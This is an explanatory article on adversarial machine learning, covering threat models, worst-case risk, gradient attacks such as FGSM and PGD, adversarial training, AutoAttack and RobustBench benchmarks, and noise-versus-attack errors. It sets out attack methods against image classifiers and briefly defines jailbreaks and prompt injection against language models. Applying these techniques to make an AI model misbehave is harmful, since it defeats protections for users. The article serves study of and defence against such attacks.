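# Adversarial examples and the definition of robustness when attackers are present

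## What an adversarial example is and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input chosen or altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies such inputs and defences against them, began with spam filters in the early 2000s and now covers image recognition, malware detection and language models. Its central observation is that a model can do well on an ordinary test and still fail on most of the inputs an attacker prepares for it.

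In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made barely visible changes to the pixels of photographs that AlexNet, then a leading image-recognition network, had labelled correctly. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in their display an ostrich. Commercial models still fail in this way. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) altered images so that a model would mistake them for a different picture chosen by the attacker. They report success rates of 60% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 97% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

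Language models can give a wrong answer when an irrelevant sentence is added to a problem. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek V3 for the probability of at least ten heads in twelve coin flips when the first two flips are heads, and it correctly answered 7/128. When the problem ended with the sentence "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives", it answered 7/32.

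### What a test on held-out data measures

A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. For example, the detectors in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; put online in 2017) compute a score from the contents of a PDF file and label the file malicious if the score is zero or more. Developers fit a classifier to a training set of labelled examples, then count its errors on a held-out test set of examples not used in training.

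A held-out test, like an opinion poll, relies on a random sample. If the test inputs are a random sample of those the model will receive in use, the error rate on a few thousand of them is a good estimate of the error rate in use. The test set usually comes from the same source as the training set, so the estimate holds in use only if future inputs also follow the training distribution.

The inputs a model receives can change for two reasons. In benign shift, nobody aims the change at the model, as when fog comes down, a lens gets dirty or a hospital buys a new scanner. An attacker, however, changes the inputs because of what the model does with them. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), an early paper on spam, explains that learning methods that track drifting data allow the source of the data to change over time, but not as a function of the classifier itself.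 Spammers drop a trick once the filter catches it and look for another, so an error rate measured on last month's mail may be a poor guide to next month's. Biggio and colleagues concluded that the classical tests are unsuitable for judging the security of a learning algorithm.

### Threat models

Testing a system against an attacker requires a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge, resources and permitted changes. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade, distinguishes several goals. Some attackers want a harmful input to pass as harmless, while others want to make the system useless to its legitimate users or extract private information from it. An attacker may also need one particular wrong label, as with the ostrich, or accept any wrong answer, as with the coins. With language models, the goal is often a forbidden output. A jailbreak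 is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce what its developer forbids. Prompt injection is text planted in material the model reads, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

An attacker may know the training data, the features that the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all of these, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Biggio and Roli also describe a gray-box attacker, who knows the type of model and can collect similar data, trains a substitute model on that data and prepares the attack on the substitute. They warn that even a black-box attacker needs some knowledge. For example, inserting code that never executes won't fool malware detectors that run a program and monitor its behavior, so the attacker must know at least roughly what the detector examines.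 Zhao and colleagues call their attack black-box, but they also tuned their images on substitute models before trying them on the commercial ones.

The perturbation set contains all the altered inputs that the threat model allows for a given original. Embedded objects are easy to add to a PDF file but hard to remove without corrupting it, so Biggio and colleagues let their attacker add keywords to a malicious file but never delete any. The budget was up to 50 additions. A budget can also limit attempts or money. Rajeev and colleagues attacked 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 had first solved correctly. They allowed 20 rounds of revision per problem and found wordings that misled the model on 574 of them.

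### Average-case and worst-case risk

Write D for the distribution of ordinary inputs, h(x) for the model's output on input x, and c(x) for the correct output. Average-case risk is the probability of an error on a random input:

Risk(h) = Pr over x from D [ h(x) ≠ c(x) ]

For the worst case, let d(x, x′) be the distance between an original x and an altered input x′, and let r be the budget. In the form that Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, recommend, worst-case risk is the probability that some permitted change to a random input causes an error:

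Risk_r(h) = Pr over x from D [ there is an x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r and h(x′) ≠ c(x′) ]

Chance picks the original, and the attacker then picks the worst input in its neighbourhood. At r = 0 the two formulas agree, and a larger r can only raise the risk. Subtracting each risk from one gives average-case and worst-case accuracy. (Other authors compare the new output with the correct label of the original, or with the model's own earlier output, and the choice can change the result.)

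The second formula can also be read in terms of the error set, meaning all the inputs on which the model is wrong. Average-case risk is the probability that an input lands in the error set, and worst-case risk is the probability that it lands within distance r of the set. Two models can have the same average-case risk but very different worst-case risks. Suppose that inputs fall evenly on a line from 0 to 1 and that a model errs only on a stretch of length 0.01 in the middle. Its average-case risk is 1%. An attacker who can move an input by up to 0.05 can cause an error from anywhere within 0.05 of the stretch, so worst-case risk is 11%. If the stretch is instead cut into ten equal pieces spaced evenly along the line, average-case risk is still 1%, but every point is within 0.05 of an error, so worst-case risk is 100%. Both models would get the same score on a held-out test. Diochnos and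 colleagues also define a model's robustness as the average distance from a random input to the nearest error, which in this example falls from about 0.25 to about 0.025 when the stretch is cut up.

The maths problems can also be used to measure the worst of several changes instead of each change alone. Rajeev and colleagues tried three added sentences on 225 problems with DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model. A remark about saving money multiplied the error rate by 1.7, a misleading hint about the answer doubled it, and the cat sentence did not change it, although they report in their summary that the cat sentence more than doubled errors. When a problem counted as failed if any of the three sentences misled the model, the failure rate was 4.5%, against a chance rate of 1.5%. This is a worst-case measure over a perturbation set with three members. Random errors can inflate it if the model's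 answers vary from run to run. A model that errs at random on 1.5% of attempts will err at least once in three independent attempts about 4.4% of the time, so unless the chance rate already allows for repeated attempts, the 4.5% figure is little evidence that the added sentences misled the model.

Larger perturbation sets have too many members to test them all, so testers run an attack, meaning a search for a bad x′, and report the attack success rate, here the share of attempted inputs on which the search finds one. A successful search shows that an error is within reach, but a failed search may have missed one that a better search would find, so this estimate of worst-case risk can only be too low. Biggio and Roli describe white-box tests as giving an upper bound on the damage an attacker can do, but this holds only when the search is good enough. In Biggio's own PDF experiments, neural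 networks seemed much harder to evade than the other detectors until the team added a term that steered the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, after which the attack succeeded far more often. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), one attack succeeded against Phi-3.5-Vision only about 2% of the time at every budget, but more than 45% of the time against Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets. This could mean that Phi is more robust or that the attack is poorly suited to it.

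Because the result depends so much on the budget, Biggio and Roli recommend plotting a classifier's performance as attacks get stronger. The curves for two classifiers can cross, so the one with better ordinary accuracy can be the worse choice when an attacker is present.

### Measuring the size of a change

Two distances are common for images. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any pixel value, max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. All the images within that limit form the L-infinity ball around the original. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²), which limits the total change but sets no separate limit on any one value.

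L2 and L-infinity limits allow different changes to an image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and shifting each of them by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 12.2. An attacker with that L2 limit could instead paint a white square, seven pixels on a side, on a black background and leave the rest of the image unchanged. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 rules out the square because no value may change by more than 8/255.

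Distance limits also serve two purposes. Biggio and colleagues wanted a distance that reflects the attacker's effort or cost, such as the number of words a spammer can change before the message stops making sense. Szegedy and colleagues wanted changes so small that the correct label could not have changed. A limit chosen to preserve the correct label may not match any constraint on a real attacker.

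Text has no obvious counterpart to the pixel limit, so someone has to judge whether the altered input still means the same thing. Rajeev and colleagues checked by hand the altered problems that had apparently misled DeepSeek R1. Only 60% were still consistent with the original problem, and the model's answer was wrong in about 80% of those, so fewer than half of the apparent successes were valid.

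### From spam filters to neural networks, 2004 to 2013

Biggio and Roli trace the first work on adversarial examples to spam filtering in 2004. Many papers date the field from 2014, when the findings on deep networks began to attract wide attention, but Biggio and Roli call this a misconception. Early in 2004, Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), relaying a BBC article, described an experiment that would now be called a black-box attack. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the mail filter POPFile, sent himself the same message 10,000 times with random words added to each copy, then trained a second filter on the copies that got through to find the best words to add.

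Dalvi and colleagues formalized the problem mathematically in the same year. They treated spam filtering as a game in which each change to a message has a cost and each message that gets through has a value, so the spammer alters a message only while the gain exceeds the cost. They noted that a spammer will not disguise an email so thoroughly that it stops selling the product. Their solution assumed that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter. In 2005, Lowd and Meek objected in *Adversarial Learning* that perfect knowledge of the filter was unrealistic. They gave efficient methods for an attacker to learn enough about a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, to construct attacks on it.

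Earlier work on evasion covered linear classifiers and a few closely related models. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues extended it to non-linear classifiers, including neural networks, by changing the input in the direction that lowers the detector's score fastest. Their linear PDF detector, set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files, missed almost every malicious file after the attacker added five to ten keywords. An attacker who had only 100 sample files and the detector's labels for them did nearly as well.

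Szegedy and colleagues studied deep networks the same year and coined the term "adversarial examples". They looked for the smallest change, in L2 distance, that would produce a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried on every network they tested. Networks still correctly classified 51% of handwritten digits under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but changes about one-sixteenth as large, computed for a particular network, reduced that network's accuracy to zero. Some of the altered digits also misled other networks, though the share ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks.

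In the earlier spam papers, the attacker wanted to sell a product and would make any change, large or small, that helped the sale. The 2013 image experiments had no attacker with a purpose. Szegedy and colleagues started from the expectation that a tiny change to a picture should not alter the label a network gives it, and showed that this expectation fails. Both lines of work use the word "robust", but a model could be robust in one sense and not the other. This leaves open which definition is right when someone is choosing the inputs.

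## Laboratory attacks on image classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues had to run a slow search for every picture they altered. Faster methods followed within four years and made attacks on image classifiers a routine laboratory experiment. In the standard version, the attacker has white-box access to the network and may change every pixel value by a small fixed amount. Most experiments use one of three public collections of labelled images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as "horse" and "truck", and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes.

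### Computing an attack from the gradient

An image classifier gives each label a probability, and a loss function turns those probabilities into one number that grows as the answer gets worse. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

During training, software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, which is how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, and then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the image's pixels, and changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

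Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which does this in a single step, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the parameters, L the loss and ε the L-infinity budget. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient at each pixel. With a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, a pixel value of 100 becomes 108 where the gradient is positive and 92 where it is negative. Ignoring the gradient's size makes sense under an L-infinity limit, because each value can change by the full budget regardless of the others.

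Goodfellow and colleagues derived the method from an argument about linear models. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of n values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The change in the score therefore grows with the number of values, even though each value changes by only ε. For example, if m is 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the score rises by about 1 on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and by about 47 on an image with 150,528 values. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its positive and negative effects on the score mostly cancel.

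"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for an attack that works on linear models to work on them too, and its error rates supported this. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.25, a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of the attacked digits wrong and a neural network got 89.4% wrong. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.1 on rescaled pixel values, another network got 87.15% wrong. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but people can still read the digits because MNIST images are nearly pure black and white.

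### Repeating the step

A single step is the best attack only if the loss keeps rising in a straight line across the whole budget. In a deep network the slope can change along the way, so an attacker does better by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this method, projected gradient descent or PGD, the standard attack:

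xᵗ⁺¹ = Π ( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves an image that has left the perturbation set back to the nearest point in it. Under an L-infinity limit, projection clips each pixel value to within ε of its original value. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of size 2, with ε set to 8. A pixel that starts at 100 and moves up at every step reaches 108 after four steps and stays there. If the gradient changes sign, the pixel moves back down. The attack starts from a random point within the limit, so an attacker can run it many times and keep the best result.

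The loss has many peaks within the budget, and PGD could get stuck on a low one. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at different places but reached very similar losses, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better adversarial examples than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attackers.

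### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues used the same attack as a defence, by writing the training problem as a minimum over models of a maximum over perturbations:

min over θ of E over (x, y) from D [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed perturbations and E is the average over the training distribution. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximization, and the developer the outer minimization. The formula closely resembles the worst-case risk defined earlier, but it uses the loss instead of a count of errors because the loss has a usable gradient. Each round of training runs PGD on a batch of images against the current network, then updates the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. If the true maximum were small for every image, no allowed perturbation could succeed. PGD only approximates that maximum, so the guarantee depends on how good the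 search is.

Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a version that needed less computation in 2014, training on an equal mix of clean images and images altered by their single-step attack. The error rate on attacked MNIST digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and errors on clean digits also fell slightly. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates under attack still at 86% to 90%. However, they measured the improvement using the same single-step attack they had trained against. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks trained this way adapted to the narrow set of images that the single step produces and had no resistance to PGD.

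Training against PGD worked much better. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' network kept 98.8% accuracy on clean digits and 89.3% under their strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, it classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after the single-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Images prepared on an ordinarily trained copy of the network, without access to the defended one, reduced accuracy only to 86.0%. Accuracy under a white-box attack can therefore be far lower than under an attack by someone without access to the defended network.

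The method also needs large networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small ones against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although the same designs learned the task under ordinary training.

### The cost in accuracy and computing

Adversarial training usually makes a model worse on clean images. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% with ordinary training, about eight points more than after adversarial training. This loss is easy to miss because papers often report a defended model's clean accuracy without the same network's undefended accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) looked up the undefended accuracy for 184 published models. The average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 points on ImageNet at 4/255, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Only two of the defended models beat their undefended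 counterparts, both by less than half a point. About half of the comparisons use a related network because nobody had published a figure for the exact one, but on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the average loss among exact matches alone is 7.9 points.

The extra computing comes from the inner search, because each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the parameters can only be updated once the search is finished. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that the usual ten-step attack makes each round of training take nine times as much computing. Longer training can also make a model less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes runs in which accuracy on attacked test images peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the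 size of the parameter updates, and then fell as training continued.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

By the late 2010s, many papers claimed high accuracy under attack, but researchers chose the attacks used to test their own defences. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. It includes two improved versions of PGD with different loss functions, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences and, as *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) reports, found lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 defences and 30 points for eight.

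Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues then built *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. A demonstration in its documentation shows why several attacks are better than one. On a sample of 50 CIFAR-10 images, one defended model classified 92% correctly without an attack and 58% under ordinary PGD. The first of AutoAttack's improved versions of PGD lowered this to 54%, and the second fooled the model on one more image, leaving 52%.

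To keep results comparable, RobustBench accepts only models that always give the same output for the same input, have usable gradients and do not run an optimization while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make the gradient harder to follow without removing the adversarial examples. The maintainers also invite attacks designed for a particular model and want to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

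### Progress on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most of the RobustBench figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 come from the same set of attacks, so they can be compared over time. The model of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy under attack of 44.04% on RobustBench in 2020, slightly below the 45.8% they had reported. An ordinarily trained network scored 0.00%.

| Year | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
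|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Adds unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network with extra data | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Adds images from a better image generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Redesigned network | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Accuracy under attack rose by about 15 points in the first two years and by about 14 in the next five. The 2024 model was still in first place in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports only slightly higher accuracy for another model, 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% on clean images. Wu, Song and colleagues ran that evaluation themselves, and their model does not appear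 in RobustBench's published list.

Much of the later progress came from training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and recent teams add millions more from image generators. Wu and colleagues measured the effect by changing the share of synthetic images while keeping the rest of the training the same. Accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9% with real images alone and 73.8% with nine synthetic images for every real one. Clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%.

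These gains also make the loss of clean accuracy look smaller than it is. Bartoldson and colleagues' model is only about one percentage point less accurate on clean images than the ordinary network in RobustBench's list, but that network is smaller and is listed only for reference. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5%, so Bartoldson and colleagues' model makes more than twelve times as many errors on clean images.

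ImageNet results are lower even though the usual budget is only half as large. RobustBench's best model classifies 78.62% of clean photographs correctly and 59.68% under attack at 4/255. An ordinary network that classifies 76.52% of clean images correctly also falls to 0.00% under attack here. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy within a single design as well. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports 82.65% clean accuracy for XCiT-L12, a transformer network, with ordinary training. RobustBench lists the adversarially trained version at 73.76% on clean images and 47.60% under attack.

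### Forecasts from scaling laws

In many areas of machine learning, performance improves predictably with more computing, more data and larger models. Researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to these results to predict what a larger training run would achieve. Two groups fitted scaling laws to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and both concluded that more computing alone would not solve the problem of adversarial examples.

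In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 models with different network sizes, loss functions, numbers of attack steps and amounts of data. They fitted the formula accuracy = C × FLOPs^α to the best model at each level of computing, where FLOPs counts the arithmetic operations used in training. They found an α of 0.01, which means that ten times as much computing raises accuracy under attack from 60% to only about 61.4%.

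The law describes Debenedetti and colleagues' training method better than it describes the limits of the field. Their best model reached 60.14%, and with the exponent they report, reaching 71% would take more than ten million times as much computing. Other teams had already reached 71% by then. Debenedetti and colleagues used one million synthetic images, while the leading models used up to 50 million of higher quality. When they tried an earlier recipe that had given its inventors 63.58%, they got only 59.92%, so some of the reported progress may depend on details that the papers do not describe.

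Bartoldson and colleagues included the quantity and quality of the synthetic images in their law. With perfect synthetic data, it has the form

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and L the loss, which in their case combines performance on clean and attacked images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E remains however large they become. Translated into accuracy, the law levels off near 90%. In a small study of their own, people also agreed with the original labels on only about 90% of attacked images, because some attacks had changed what the picture seemed to show. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching this level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. Their own best model used a little over 10²¹ operations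 and 300 million synthetic images.

The results since then fit a forecast of slow growth. Wu and colleagues reached 74.97%, about one point above the 2024 record, by training a larger transformer for five times as long as their starting model. But this is weak evidence for the forecast. The CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's July 2026 survey of RobustBench date from 2024 at the latest, so progress may have slowed partly because fewer teams are competing. A forecast based on current methods also cannot anticipate a better method, as the jump from synthetic data showed.

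Results beyond CIFAR-10 also suggest that size alone helps only modestly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, the attack success rate was 3.2% lower for models trained on ten times as much data and 13.4% lower for models ten times as large. Some models trained on carefully selected images resisted attacks better than others trained on much larger collections.

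### Are the perturbations meaningful?

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on the linear behaviour of networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued instead that photographs contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that do help predict the label of a new photograph. They called these patterns non-robust features, because a small perturbation can erase them or replace them with the patterns of another class. A network trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps, including these.

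To test the idea, they used PGD with a small L2 budget to alter each CIFAR-10 training image so that an ordinary network would give it a chosen label, usually a wrong one. They then relabelled the image with that label. To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary photographs with mostly wrong labels, such as a clear picture of a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on clean images with correct labels.

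When Ilyas and colleagues chose the labels at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the clean test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. In a second version, they gave every image of a class the label of the next class in the list. The features a person sees in the pictures then consistently pointed to the wrong label, so a network that relied on them would do worse than guessing. The new network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly. The researchers concluded that the perturbations contained patterns that also predict the labels of clean images.

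Several researchers published objections in the online journal *Distill* later that year. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network did not learn to classify clean images, so at least some adversarial examples are just errors of a particular network. Gabriel Goh found that traces of ordinary, visible features could explain part of the result with random labels, but not the result with shifted labels. Eric Wallace trained a network, without any attack, only on images that an earlier network had misclassified, using the earlier network's wrong answers as labels. The new network did far better than guessing on clean images, which suggests that the new network in the original experiment may also have been recovering what the first network had learned.

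Ilyas and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are bugs, and their experiment did not require all of them to be features. The result with shifted labels is good evidence that some perturbations contain information that is useful on clean images. If so, some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training is unavoidable for a given amount of data, because a network that ignores fragile patterns also ignores information that would help it classify clean images.

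### What a white-box attack can establish

A successful attack is easy to verify because anyone with the network can measure the change to the image and run the altered image through the network to check the label. The 0.00% scores of ordinary networks are therefore as reliable as any result in the field, as long as the original label still fits the altered image.

An unsuccessful attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Mądry and colleagues describe a defence whose inventors reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which leaves no classifier able to recover the label. The reported accuracy reflected the single-step attack used in the test, which did not find this perturbation even though it requires no gradient.

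Standard tests can also give different accuracy scores for the same model. Bunzel lists one RobustBench model at 75.28%, which would put it in first place, while RobustBench's own list gives it 73.10%. The difference may arise because RobustBench's list records the lowest accuracy found by any attack, including attacks designed for that model.

The conjecture about PGD has held up well for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained, since AutoAttack found only slightly more errors three years later. But they acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out isolated peaks where the loss is much higher. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images around one original. Showing that the network classifies all of them correctly requires a certificate, a mathematical proof that covers the whole set at once.

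## The same systems tested under chance and under attack

Testing a random sample of those images cannot replace a proof, because random changes have far less effect than changes chosen by an attacker. The earlier example had a linear score with 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a change of 8/255 to every input. An attacker who chooses the sign of each change can move the score by about 0.96. If the signs are random, the increases and decreases mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.017.

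The gap grows with the square root of the number of inputs. When n independent pushes have random signs, their average is zero and their variances add, so the typical size of the total is √n times one push. An attacker who chooses the signs gets a total of n times one push, an advantage of n/√n = √n. That is about 55 for 3,072 inputs and 388 for a photograph with 150,528 values. Repeating the random test hardly helps, since fewer than one try in 100 million would raise the score by even 0.1.

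Deep networks show the same contrast, as they did in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments with noisy digits. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) explains it by the position of the decision boundary, where a network's label changes. When researchers plot the labels along two random directions from an image, the boundary usually appears far away, but it can be very close along other directions.

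### Predicting attacks from errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this geometry to predict how close the nearest error should be. They considered Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel value independently by an amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For a linear model, the decision boundary is flat, and only the part of the noise that points straight at it can carry an image across. That part is also normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the boundary lies at L2 distance d, the error rate μ in noise is therefore Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Solving for d gives

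d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

In one example, a linear model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image when the Gaussian noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image. CIFAR-10 images have n = 3,072 dimensions, so a typical noisy copy is σ√n, or 5.54, from the clean image, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error. If the images had only three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

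The formula also shows why a low error rate in noise gives little protection against an attacker. Lowering the rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the boundary, from 0.23 to 0.48. When all weights have the same size, as in the linear score above, an attacker who may change each value by 8/255 can cross a boundary up to 1.74 away. To put the boundary out of reach, the model would need an error rate of about 10⁻⁶⁷ in this noise, which is too low for any test to measure.

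Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on trained ones. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including some trained on noisy images and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Most results lay close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors farther away than predicted. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter than those measured.

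In one of their examples, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, PGD found an error at 0.024. A prediction based on one wrong label can therefore greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

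Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that does not assume a flat boundary, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Take all the noisy copies of one image and suppose that a classifier gets a share μ of them wrong, with μ below one half. The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is then at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the error set. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, so no other shape does better at the same error rate. Across five networks, the distances that PGD found were already close to the limit. (Similar bounds exist for other distributions.)

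The theorem covers noisy images, which already lie far from the original, so it does not rule out a classifier that makes errors on very noisy images but not on images close to the clean one. Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits is partly like this. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training had made it more robust to small perturbations without improving its accuracy in noise.

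### Are attack errors and noise errors the same phenomenon?

Ford and colleagues concluded that errors under attack and errors in noise are two forms of the same phenomenon. If they are right, methods that reduce one kind of error should usually reduce the other. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved accuracy in noise, and training on noisy images moderately improved accuracy under attack. But a network trained on noise with σ = 0.15 still made many errors on new noisy images, classifying 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

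Ford and colleagues also tested several published defences for ImageNet that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, random resizing and methods that remove noise. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. They therefore recommend testing new defences in noise as a quick check, because the test needs no attack and does not depend on gradients. If a defence is said to resist small perturbations but does not improve accuracy in noise, there is reason to doubt the claim.

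Passing the check is weaker evidence. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) found that a defence that attackers had already bypassed still made models substantially more robust to common perturbations. A method can therefore help under chance conditions even if it fails against an attacker.

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a benchmark called ImageNet-C that covers other kinds of chance damage besides noise. It has 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog, snow, low contrast and compression, each at five levels of severity. Software applies these 75 corruptions to ImageNet test images without regard to the model, so the benchmark measures average-case accuracy under simulated benign shift. They found that the newer ResNets had almost the same relative robustness to corruption as AlexNet.

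When Ford and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on the same kinds of corruption, adversarial training improved the average score, and its advantage over noise training was clearest on blurred images. But it lowered accuracy on images with fog or altered contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, the ordinary network classified 85.7% of images correctly and the adversarially trained one 55.3%. All of these corruptions are benign shifts, so a single phenomenon could explain the whole result only if it covered noise and blur but not fog.

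A difference in how the test images were saved had an even larger effect. An ImageNet network trained on noisy images classified 57% of the noisiest test images correctly when software added the noise in memory, but only 10% on the published files, which contain the same noise saved as JPEG images. People can hardly see the difference, and nobody chose it to fool the network. Over all five noise levels, training on noise raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the compressed files. Most of the improvement was specific to the exact noise used in training.

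ImageNet-C may also make models look worse than they would be in use. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes a later objection that the benchmark gives a model no prior knowledge of a corruption, even when the model encounters the same one repeatedly. A camera with a dirty lens produces similar blur in every picture, so a system could adapt to it. An attacker, however, can alter the images in a different way once the system has adapted.

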